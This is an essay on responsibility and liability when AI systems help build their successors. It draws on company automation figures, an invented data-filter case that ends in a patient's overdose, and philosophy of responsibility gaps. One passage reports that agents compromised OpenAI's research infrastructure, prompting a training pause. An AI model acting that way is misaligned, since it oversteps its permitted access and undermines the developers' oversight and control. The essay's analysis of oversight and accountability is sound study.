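# Who is responsible when AI systems help to design their successors

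## How AI systems help to build their successors, and what it means to be responsible

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Companies such as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now give a large part of this work to their existing models. This practice is called AI R&D automation. A successor is a model that an earlier AI model helped to design, train or test. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines the practice broadly as any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D. The term therefore covers both a programmer who accepts a suggested line of code and thousands of agents (AI programs that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps) running experiments overnight.

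Recursive self-improvement is the most extreme case, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human involvement and each generation is better at developing the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that the company has not reached that point and that reaching it is possible but not inevitable.

Eventually, a successor that people rely on will harm someone. When a product is faulty, people usually look for the person who made the mistake and the company that employed them. If an AI model made the mistake, no one can sue or punish it in the usual sense. Some philosophers and lawyers think this leaves a responsibility gap, in which blame or liability seems called for but no one meets the conditions for it. Others think no such gap exists. Much depends on which parts of the work the company delegated to the model and which it kept.

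### Where a current model enters the making of the next

A large language model is built in stages. In pre-training, the developer (the company that trains a model and decides whether to use or release it) trains a neural network on an enormous body of text until it predicts that text well. In post-training, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good answers. The model is then tested, and the developer decides whether to release it. Existing models now take part in nearly every stage.

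The first way AI systems help to build their successors is by writing code. Agents now write most of the programs that feed in the data, spread the calculation over thousands of chips and record the results. People notice when a fault in this code crashes the training run, but some faults leave a slightly wrong calculation running for weeks.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists generating and filtering pre-training data among the jobs that companies give to agents. A filter is a program that scores each document and discards those below some threshold. The successor is not trained on the discarded documents, and their absence shows in the finished model only as missing knowledge or errors.

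In post-training, something has to grade the successor's answers. A simple program can check a sum, but the grader for an essay or a piece of medical advice is often another model. Its grades are the reward signal, so training adjusts the successor to produce more of whatever scored well. If the grader gave higher grades to confident answers, whether or not they were right, the successor would learn to answer confidently.

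Agents also run the experiments: they launch training runs, monitor them and fix what breaks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that several of the company's teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell over the year as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

Pistillo and colleagues describe how agents generate the questions and simulated environments that developers use to test a new model, and how they summarise, filter and analyse the results before people see them. Some agents also check code that other agents wrote, and others monitor agents' activity for harmful behaviour.

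Pistillo and colleagues sort this work into three kinds of delegation. Execution is doing the work, such as writing the filter. Review is checking it, which includes watching agents for bad behaviour and judging the quality of their plans and results. Decision-making consists of setting direction and authorisation. Setting direction means choosing which questions to study and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving steps where a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse, such as starting an expensive training run, releasing a model or loosening the oversight of agents.

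A company can hand over execution and keep the other two, but it may not continue to, because each delegation creates pressure for the next. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why. If AI speeds up a share *p* of a process by a factor *s*, the whole process runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work practically instantaneous. The remaining 10% takes as long as before, so the whole process can run at most ten times as fast. Automating half of that remainder doubles the limit to twenty. The less work people keep, the more speed a company gains by automating another piece of it. Anthropic's experience fits the formula. Pistillo and colleagues cite its statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become the company's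 bottleneck.

### How much of the work the models now do

The most widely circulated figure is that, as of November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, or accepts into the shared body of programs its staff use. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, mentions an earlier company figure of more than 80%. These figures measure who typed the code. An engineer who works out an idea in detail, has Claude write it up and corrects the result twice counts the same as one who asks for "something faster" and accepts whatever comes back, although the difference between them matters a great deal when deciding who is responsible.

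Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, comes closer to describing the difference. It uses a six-level automation scale from the research group Epoch AI. AI takes no part at AL0 and gives lighter forms of help at AL1 and AL2. At AL3, labeled "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At AL4, labeled "AI leads", agents do most of the task from start to finish from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct the course and approve the results. AL5 is full autonomy.

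By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

The method deserves some caution because one Claude model graded how much another had done. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news summary from IT之家, reports that Anthropic listed about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Park notes that outside verification would require a shared method and a check on the judging model, by a third party or by another company's model. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to be mostly an artefact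 of grading, but I would not rely on the exact figure.

When an AI "leads" work at AL4, a person still approves the output. The definition therefore does not support Pistillo and colleagues' reading of the 26% as a sign that high-level decisions, including safety assessments and deployment, are passing to agents. They also conclude elsewhere in their report that consequential go/no-go decisions remain under human control. The more modest inference is that for about a quarter of the work, people no longer make the many small choices along the way, such as where to set a filter's threshold, and a fault can enter unnoticed in those choices.

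OpenAI publishes different measures. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one agent workday. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the human total. By November 18, when OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), the ratio was 5.7. These figures measure how long agents run rather than what they accomplish, so an agent that fails at a task for eight hours still adds a full workday to the count.

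EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November estimates. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. An engineer who checked that code no more carefully than the monitoring work would be ignoring the company's own estimates, and a court might well take that into account.

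The most thorough outside study so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

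The central estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

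According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and the models could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders trying to establish who did what inside a developer also have incomplete evidence, and usually far less access than METR had. In January, CSET complained that public knowledge of AI R&D automation depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies, and that is still largely true.

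In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. METR also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

### What people still decide

According to OpenAI's September report, people at the company set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Some of the report's data support this. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying in November that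 "humans are still central to AI development".

In July 2026, OpenAI used its authority over training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service on which training ran and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Across the industry, according to Pistillo and colleagues, the consequential go/no-go decisions rest with chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers in charge of the companies' scaling policies.

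The boundary between what people do and what AI systems do is moving. In one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment themselves, and a person's only meaningful role was to set the direction. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must review and approve certain decisions, but has not yet said which. A person can also have the formal power to approve a decision while knowing very little about it, because people look at only a tiny fraction of what agents do.

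### The data-filter case

The following case is invented and is simpler than anything that would happen at a real company. It lets readers compare the competing views of responsibility using the same facts.

A developer is preparing the training data for a new model, B. It asks its current model, A, to write a filter that removes low-quality medical text. Model A writes one that penalises pages full of numbers and abbreviations. Most of those pages are junk, but some are tables showing how to reduce drug doses for patients with poor kidney function, and the filter removes those too.

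An engineer has to approve the filter. The developer's rules allow engineers to rely on an AI-written summary, and the summary for this filter says that it removes badly formatted and duplicate pages. It does not mention dosing tables. The engineer reads the summary and approves the filter without opening the code or a sample of the discarded pages. A separate AI reviewer, which could also have stopped the filter, checks the code for errors, finds none and passes it.

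The developer trains model B on the filtered data. Before release, the developer tests it on medical questions, but none about patients with kidney disease. The developer's executives authorise the release. A software company then builds model B into a product that advises hospital staff, and a hospital buys it. A doctor asks the product what dose of a drug to give a patient with failing kidneys. Model B gives the dose for a healthy adult, the doctor prescribes it, and the drug injures the patient.

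Nobody involved knew that the tables were missing. These are the parties who might have to answer for the injury:

| Party | Part in the events | What was available to it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Wrote the filter | The instruction and the documents |
| The engineer | Approved the filter | The summary; also the code and the discarded pages, unread |
| The AI reviewer | Passed the filter | The code |
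| The managers who wrote the approval rules | Let engineers rely on AI summaries | Whatever the developer knew about how reliable such summaries were |
| The executives | Authorised model B's release | Test results with no kidney questions |
| The developer, as a company | Trained and supplied model B | Everything its staff and records held |
| The software company | Built and sold the hospital product | Model B itself and the developer's documentation |
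| The hospital | Bought the product and put it in front of staff | The product, its instructions and any trial of its own |
| The doctor | Prescribed the dose | The patient's record and medical training |

The software company is a deployer, a company or person that puts a model to use, often inside another product. The hospital is also a deployer, in a sense. The list could also include outside testers, or a regulator that allowed the product onto the market. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is hard to blame any one of them for it, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

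### Four senses of responsibility

The question of which of these parties is "responsible" combines at least four questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding of the four kinds. A party has it if its actions were one of the causes of the outcome, whether or not they were the main one. Storms and broken valves can be causes, so model A can also be causally responsible for the injury.

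Porter and colleagues test for causes with what lawyers call the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) condition. A factor was a cause of an injury if it belonged to a set of factors that together were enough to bring the injury about, and the rest would not have been enough without it. In the data-filter case, the set includes the filter, the engineer's approval, the AI reviewer's pass, the training run, the release, the sale to the hospital and the doctor's prescription. If any one of these had been missing, the others would not have produced the injury, so each was a cause.

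Under the simpler but-for test, which courts use, an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This test and the NESS condition agree here, but they give different answers when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the developer had run two filters side by side, discarding a page if either rejected it, and both rejected the dosing tables. If either filter had been missing, the other would still have removed the tables, so under the but-for test neither was a cause, which is absurd. Under the NESS condition both were causes, because each belongs to a sufficient set that leaves out the other. This kind of duplication could easily arise where many agents work on the same data.

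Role responsibility is what people mean when they say that something is somebody's job. It covers tasks as well as moral and legal duties. The engineer's role was to approve filters, and the hospital's role includes choosing safe equipment. Model A had a task but, on Porter and colleagues' view, no duties. Porter and colleagues also give criteria for whether a role is fair to the person who holds it. Among other things, that person should have a clear statement of the role, have enough time and support to carry it out, and not have to neglect another duty to do so. If the developer had asked the engineer to approve two hundred filters a day, the role would have failed that test, and attention would shift from the engineer to whoever designed the job.

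Being morally responsible for an outcome means being a fitting target of blame or praise for it. Causing the outcome is necessary but not sufficient. Philosophers generally also require some control over what happened and some knowledge of it, or at least blameworthy ignorance. The engineer had control, because refusing would have stopped the filter. The knowledge requirement is harder to judge, because the engineer did not know about the tables but could have found out by looking. Whether it was blameworthy not to look depends on what we can reasonably expect of someone in that job.

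Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot be morally responsible because they are not voluntary actors, meaning that they cannot choose not to act as they do. Other writers deny AI systems responsibility on the grounds that they lack consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act for reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues do treat a company as a moral agent, but only in a weak sense that reduces to the agency of its members. On this view, if no member of the developer's staff did anything very wrong in the data-filter case, it is unclear what the company's blame would consist of.

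Legal responsibility, or liability, is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept another remedy. A party can be liable even if no one would blame it morally, and a person who behaved disgracefully may not be liable. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. Model A and the AI reviewer therefore cannot owe damages, but companies can because they are legal persons.

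Accountability, which overlaps with all of these, is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. An executive can be accountable to a board or a regulator for the release of model B without being to blame for the filter.

### The basic terms of liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person doing the same job would have, and caused the harm as a result. In the patient's case, the argument about the engineer would depend on whether a reasonable engineer in 2026 would open the discarded pages or trust the summary. If the whole industry trusts summaries, the defence can cite that as evidence of reasonable care, although courts sometimes find a common practice careless.

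Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault. Roughly, the claimant must show that the defendant's product or activity was of the kind the rule covers and that it caused the harm. A company can take every reasonable precaution and still have to pay damages. In the data-filter case, the engineer's diligence would therefore be largely irrelevant, but the patient would still have to prove causation and, where the rule concerns defective products, a defect.

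Causation has a factual side, which the but-for and NESS tests address, and a legal one. Many causes pass those tests, so courts then decide which are close enough to the harm to count. A later choice by somebody else can sometimes break the chain of causation. The software company might argue that the doctor's decision to prescribe broke it. The doctor's lawyers would reply that the product's whole purpose was to inform that decision.

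A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have expected that kind of harm at the time of acting. Foreseeability helps to settle both whether someone was careless and how far their liability extends. It depends a good deal on how the harm is described, because a narrower description makes the injury look more like bad luck. The engineer could hardly have foreseen that a rule about numbers and abbreviations would lead to an overdose in a patient with kidney disease. It is much easier to foresee that a filter for medical text might remove something important, and that a model trained on the remaining text might then give bad medical advice.

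## The argument that no one is fully responsible

Nobody in the data-filter case expected a patient to receive an overdose. Several philosophers argue that when machines learn or make design choices, the people involved often lack the control and knowledge that blame requires. If so, such cases leave a responsibility gap, in which no one is fully responsible for the harm.

### Control and knowledge

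Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the argument its standard form:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The people who make and operate learning machines have too little control over what those machines do, and too little knowledge of it.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold them responsible for it.

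Matthias supports the first premise with how people already assign responsibility for ordinary machines. A manual describes to the operator what the machine will do, so the manufacturer hands over control along with the machine. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias also imagines a case where neither has control, in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm and signals take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, no one is to blame and society absorbs the loss.

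The second premise rests on how learning systems work. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The lift learns by trial and error, so its designer has to permit some errors. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular morning.

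The designer also cannot see what the system has learned by inspecting it. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find a mistake and correct it, but someone who trains a neural network has to test it on examples to find mistakes. Matthias thinks it matters even more that no one can see what information the network lacks. Model B, for example, never learned about reduced doses for kidney patients, and an engineer who examined the network itself would have had little chance of noticing.

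But the second premise is weaker than it looks. Matthias relies heavily on machines that keep learning after delivery, whereas model B's fault was already there when the developer tested the model, and one well-chosen question might have exposed it. He also asks whether the maker could have predicted the machine's specific behaviour, but blame rarely depends on such specific foresight. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame even without knowing which child would step into the road. Matthias comes close to admitting this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warning of the dangers.

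### Ruling out the candidates

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft identifies them correctly and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks whom a court should try.

When an armed aircraft attacks the wrong targets, its programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they had warned the army that this sometimes happens, the army accepted the risk. And if the aircraft learns and chooses for itself, Sparrow thinks blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

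Sparrow argues that the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander who sent it. The commander seems a better candidate because officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, but Sparrow points out that a shell does not choose its target. As for punishing the machine itself, he argues that punishment requires an offender who can suffer, and whose suffering would trouble us if the offender turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet that condition.

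Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to be outside the commander's control but too immature to bear the blame. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

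The argument by elimination works only to the extent that the machine is autonomous, and Sparrow accepted that the weapons of 2007 were still much like artillery. Model A falls somewhere between artillery and a fully autonomous machine. It chose how to recognise junk pages, but the developer set the aim, and there is no evidence in the case that model A had aims of its own. The developer's staff therefore cannot deny responsibility for the filter as easily as Sparrow's programmers could for the bombing.

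Sparrow also considers a rule that a person must approve every attack. He expects military competition to erode it because people are slow, much as Amdahl's law gives AI companies a reason to delegate more. Even while the rule lasts, the person may depend on a machine for the facts. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame for firing. The engineer who approved the filter similarly relied on an AI-written summary. But the engineer could have opened the discarded pages, while the pilot has seconds to decide and no way to check.

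### The retribution gap

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together. John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) shows why it helps to separate compensation from punishment. A victim's claim for money is comparatively easy to satisfy, because the law can make one party pay for another's acts, impose strict liability or set up an insurance fund. Punishment is harder to justify. Retributivists, who think that wrongdoers should suffer in proportion to what they deserve, require culpability, which Danaher takes to mean intention, recklessness or gross negligence rather than ordinary carelessness.

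His argument starts from the psychological claim that when someone suffers harm, people look for a culprit to punish. Many legal philosophers think they are right to. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm, so people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But the robots lack the mental capacities that guilt requires, and the makers neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk of it. People will therefore want to punish someone for these harms even though no one deserves it.

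To support the psychological claim, Danaher cites experiments by Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people tend to punish according to how blameworthy the offender was, even when they say they favour deterrence. He adds that large teams dilute blame among the makers. Even where some link to the harm remains, each programmer's share of the blame is small compared with the injury.

A strict retributivist can reply that if no one deserves punishment, nothing has gone wrong when no one receives it. Danaher accepts this, but worries that people who still want someone punished may lose trust in the courts or find a scapegoat. He recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

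In the data-filter case, the engineer is the obvious scapegoat because their name is on the approval. But the developer's own rules allowed engineers to rely on summaries, so it would be hard to call the approval grossly negligent. Model A could also be a scapegoat. Danaher cites a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it acted more independently, and he warns that manufacturers could exploit such tendencies to deflect blame from themselves. A developer that calls its model the "author" of a filter may benefit in the same way.

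### Many hands and blameless acts

Danaher's point about large teams is an old one. Dennis Thompson (1980) described it among government officials as the problem of many hands. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility, but he does not conclude that no one is responsible. He would judge each official personally, by what that official caused and willed, and consider each excuse separately.

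His method suits cases in which several people each did something slightly wrong. The data-filter case, as told, looks like one of these, because the engineer skipped a check, the managers wrote a lax rule and the testers left out kidney patients. Each may deserve blame for part of the outcome, even if no one deserves blame for all of it. The method is less useful when everyone acted acceptably and the outcome was still terrible.

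*Faultless responsibility* (Luciano Floridi, 2016) addresses that harder situation. Morally neutral acts can add up to something good or bad, although ethicists often assume they can't. In overgrazing, a familiar example, one more cow does no noticeable damage to a common pasture, but enough cows ruin it. Floridi calls such a result a distributed moral action, meaning a good or evil outcome that a network of agents produces through interactions that are neutral in themselves or too slight to matter morally. The agents can be people, programs or mixtures of both. Floridi had earlier called the general phenomenon "distributed morality".

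An ethics based on intentions misses these outcomes for a logical reason. Suppose Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*. It does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause *C*. If neither does, and blame requires intention, then neither is to blame for *C*, however bad it is.

Floridi's solution is to assign responsibility without looking for fault. He takes the model from the training of neural networks, which sends the error in the output back through the network to adjust the connections. The procedure has five steps:

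1. Identify the bad outcome.
2. Find the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in that network as equally and fully responsible by default.
4. Correct the outcome by getting the agents to change what they do.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

An agent can escape responsibility by showing that it was not involved. Everyone must know the rule in advance, so that they have a reason to restrain themselves and one another.

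Two rulings of the Dutch Supreme Court illustrate the default and its exceptions. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In a 1948 case where three did so, the court held all three fully responsible, because each could easily have fixed the problem. On the river Merwede, up to three boats may moor side by side. In a 1931 case where a fourth joined them, the court held only the fourth responsible, because fixing the problem would have been much harder for the other three.

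In the data-filter case, everyone from the engineer to the doctor would start out fully responsible. The hospital could then argue that it was like the first three boats, since it had no access to model B's training data. The developer is more like one of the cyclists, because it could easily have added kidney questions to its tests. Even model A might belong to the network. Floridi requires only that an agent act with some independence, interact with others and be able to change its behaviour by learning, and he thinks some artificial agents qualify.

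He admits that the scheme can be unfair to people who could not have prevented the harm, that it may make everyone too cautious, and that refusing to go along is harder on a young employee than on a successful executive. His main answer to the unfairness is that the scheme is meant to prevent harm, not to punish. But if full responsibility no longer implies blame, the scheme does not close the gap in blame, because the patient's family still has no one to resent, even though people have a reason to fix the approval process.

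### Four gaps rather than one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem into four gaps. The table applies this division to the data-filter case.

| Gap | What is missing | In the data-filter case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Partly open: several people may deserve a little blame, but far less than the injury seems to call for |
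| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another what they did and why | Open at first, because the doctor cannot explain the product's advice; the developer could narrow it by examining the filter |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can justify their decisions to a public forum | Open if the hospital is public and the developer keeps its records secret; it does not arise for a private hospital |
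| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Open before anyone was hurt, because the approval rules taught engineers that reading a summary was enough |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the developer found the faulty rule and published it, everyone would have an explanation, but no one would deserve serious blame. If the developer dismissed the engineer instead, the demand for a culprit might fade while the approval rule stayed in force, and the next engineer would be no more likely to check.

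Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap existed before learning machines, because bureaucracies and corporations can produce it without them. Learning systems make it worse because their technical opacity gives more people a legitimate excuse, and people who can expect to be excused have less reason to be careful.

### When a machine does the building

Matthias's manufacturer and Sparrow's commander deal directly with the machine that does the harm. In successor design, a person directs model A, which makes something that shapes model B, such as a filter for its training data, and model B then affects the public. The conditions of control and knowledge have to hold at each step. The engineer needs to understand the filter, and someone also needs to understand how it will change model B. An engineer could read every line of the filter and still not know what a model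 trained on the remaining pages would get wrong.

Uncertainty can grow along the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that people correctly anticipate the effects of any one step 90% of the time, and that errors at different steps are independent. They will then be right about two steps in a row 81% of the time, and about five in a row only 59% of the time.

More steps also create more places to catch a mistake. If two reviewers each miss one fault in ten, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same fault only one time in a hundred. But in the data-filter case, AI systems wrote the summary and reviewed the code, and systems with similar training may well overlook the same things.

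The developer can also control the last step without understanding the earlier ones, because it can test model B and refuse to release it. This is probably the best reply to the multi-step argument, though it assumes that somebody thinks of the right test. Agents now write some of the tests too, as Pistillo and colleagues describe.

The chain can grow without anyone deciding that it should. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt (2025) asks whether an AI agent may delegate work to other agents, and who should be liable when harm occurs. If model A had passed the job to a second agent, the engineer would have approved the work of a system that no person had instructed.

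Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang (2025) argue in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* that it is often impossible in practice to tell which parts of joint work came from the person and which from the machine. The person's requests respond to the agent's earlier output, the agent adapts to those requests, and its behaviour also varies by chance. They conclude that the law may have to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent, because no one can apply different standards to contributions they can't tell apart.

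In the data-filter case, the contributions are easy to separate because model A wrote the filter and the engineer approved it. If the two had revised it together forty times, it might have been impossible to tell which of them wrote the rule that discarded the dosing tables. That would not mean no one was responsible. When two colleagues write a report and neither remembers who added a false sentence, people usually expect both to answer for it. Being unable to separate the contributions matters most in judging the engineer's personal blame, and much less for a claim against the developer, which employs the engineer and runs the model.

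Most parts of the multi-step argument are old. The problem of many hands predates computers, and Sparrow had already discussed people who approve decisions based on a machine's report. Matthias even described a machine that builds another program. In genetic programming, a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps the more successful ones and recombines them. Matthias wrote that this puts a layer of machine-generated code between the programmer and the product, and takes away even the minimal control that other methods allow the programmer.

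Successor design therefore seems to create a larger gap in responsibility rather than a new kind of gap, except that it can also remove the most natural candidate for blame. In the government offices that Thompson studied, everyone who contributed to a decision was an official whom an investigator could ask for reasons. A person would once have written a medical-text filter too, and could have answered for any carelessness, but Model A now does that work. Genetic programming also removed the human author on a small scale, but AI companies now delegate a large share of their design work.

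### How far the data-filter case supports the argument

The case as first told only partly supports the argument, because the engineer could have looked at the discarded pages and did not. How much that matters depends on what the engineer would have found. Suppose one discarded page in 10,000 was a dosing table, and a conscientious engineer would have read 200 discarded pages at random. The chance of seeing even one table would have been about 2%. Approving the filter without reading any of those pages would still have been careless, but reading a sample would probably not have prevented the patient's injury. Causation would therefore be hard to prove in a negligence claim based on that carelessness, and it would be hard to blame the engineer for the injury itself.

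The gap is widest if everyone was careful. The patient could have received the same overdose even if the engineer had read 200 pages and found nothing wrong, and the testers had used a respected set of medical questions that happened to omit kidney disease. It would then be very hard to find an individual who deserves blame, and Matthias's conclusion looks right for the engineer and the testers. It is less certain for the developer and its managers, who chose to let a model write the filter and decided how much checking to pay for. Those who hold that delegators remain responsible start with that choice.

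## The argument that those who delegate remain responsible

The developer presumably let a model write the filter because it was faster. Several philosophers think that choices like this keep people responsible for what a machine does, even if no one could predict or steer its individual steps. They disagree about why, and about what exactly people are responsible for.

### Machines as supervised collaborators

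Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, objects to the idea that the machine acts on its own. He argues that unpredictability alone excuses no one. Someone who uses a device they know to be dangerous and random is plainly responsible for the harm it does. A gap in responsibility could arise only if the machine were an independent agent, and he thinks today's machines are not. A self-driving car pursues goals and follows rules, but people set those goals and can stop the car or change its software.

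He compares the situation to a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The robbery is the adult's idea, and the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. We hold the adult responsible even though the child carries the gun and does most of the work.

Model A is in some ways like the child. Nyholm suggests finding the responsible people in such a partnership by asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands roughly how it works. For model A, the answer is always the developer or someone on its staff, but not always the same person. The engineer could have stopped the filter, the managers decided how engineers should check such work, and perhaps no one was observing model A.

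De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that gaps remain where many people are involved without obviously collaborating. That describes the relationship between the developer, the software company and the hospital better than the one between colleagues at the developer. Sebastian Köhler's *Instrumental Robots* (2020) rejects the collaboration view and treats the machine as an instrument, so people answer for it as they would for any other tool they use. Both approaches hold the developer responsible for the filter.

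Nyholm concedes that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people lost control of a machine and could neither stop nor update it. His account therefore seems to depend on supervision, and an engineer who reads a short summary supervises very little. But an adult who sent the child into the bank and went home would be no less responsible, which suggests that starting the robbery matters more than watching it. Unlike robbing a bank, though, asking a model to write a filter is not wrong from the outset, so something else has to explain what the developer did wrong, and carelessness is the obvious candidate.

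### Carelessness, and what is left without it

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. The engineer could not control it or predict what it would do, but is still to blame. Königs concludes that a machine's autonomy does not excuse negligence, recklessness or malice. He challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine had caused the damage, but is blameless because the machine was autonomous.

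The data-filter case suggests an answer. A person who writes a rule against numbers in medical text has good reason to think of drug doses while writing it. When model A writes the rule, no person is prompted to think of them. An engineer who then reads 200 discarded pages and sees nothing wrong may have done all that anyone could ask, even though the bad rule is still there. Königs could reply that it was careless to use a rule that no person had read. The disagreement would then be about how much a delegator must check, a more ordinary question than whether machines have agency.

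Königs also argues that any remaining gaps would do little harm. They would not encourage carelessness, because they arise only where people were careful, and careless people still face blame, compensation claims and punishment. This is a good reply as long as others can tell who was careful. If a patient's family cannot find out whether the engineer read 200 pages or none, the risk of blame gives the engineer little reason to read them.

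Königs's example also leaves out the problem of many hands, which makes the developer's case hard. He stipulates that one person designed, built and operated the vehicle in order to avoid that problem.

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that technology does not create a gap in responsibility. According to Danaher's summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), there is no gap if we can trace responsibility to a person. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, then no one is, so the demand for someone to blame is a mistake and there is still no gap. Tigard also holds that responsibility is flexible enough for some forms of it to extend to machines.

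In the second half of the argument, its defenders accept most of what Matthias claimed, that sometimes no one is responsible, and deny only that anything is missing in those cases. This seems right for a death by lightning, but it is less convincing for an injury that follows from a company's decision about how to save time, because the patient's family can point to people who gained from the arrangement and could have refused it.

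### Controlling a risk without controlling the harm

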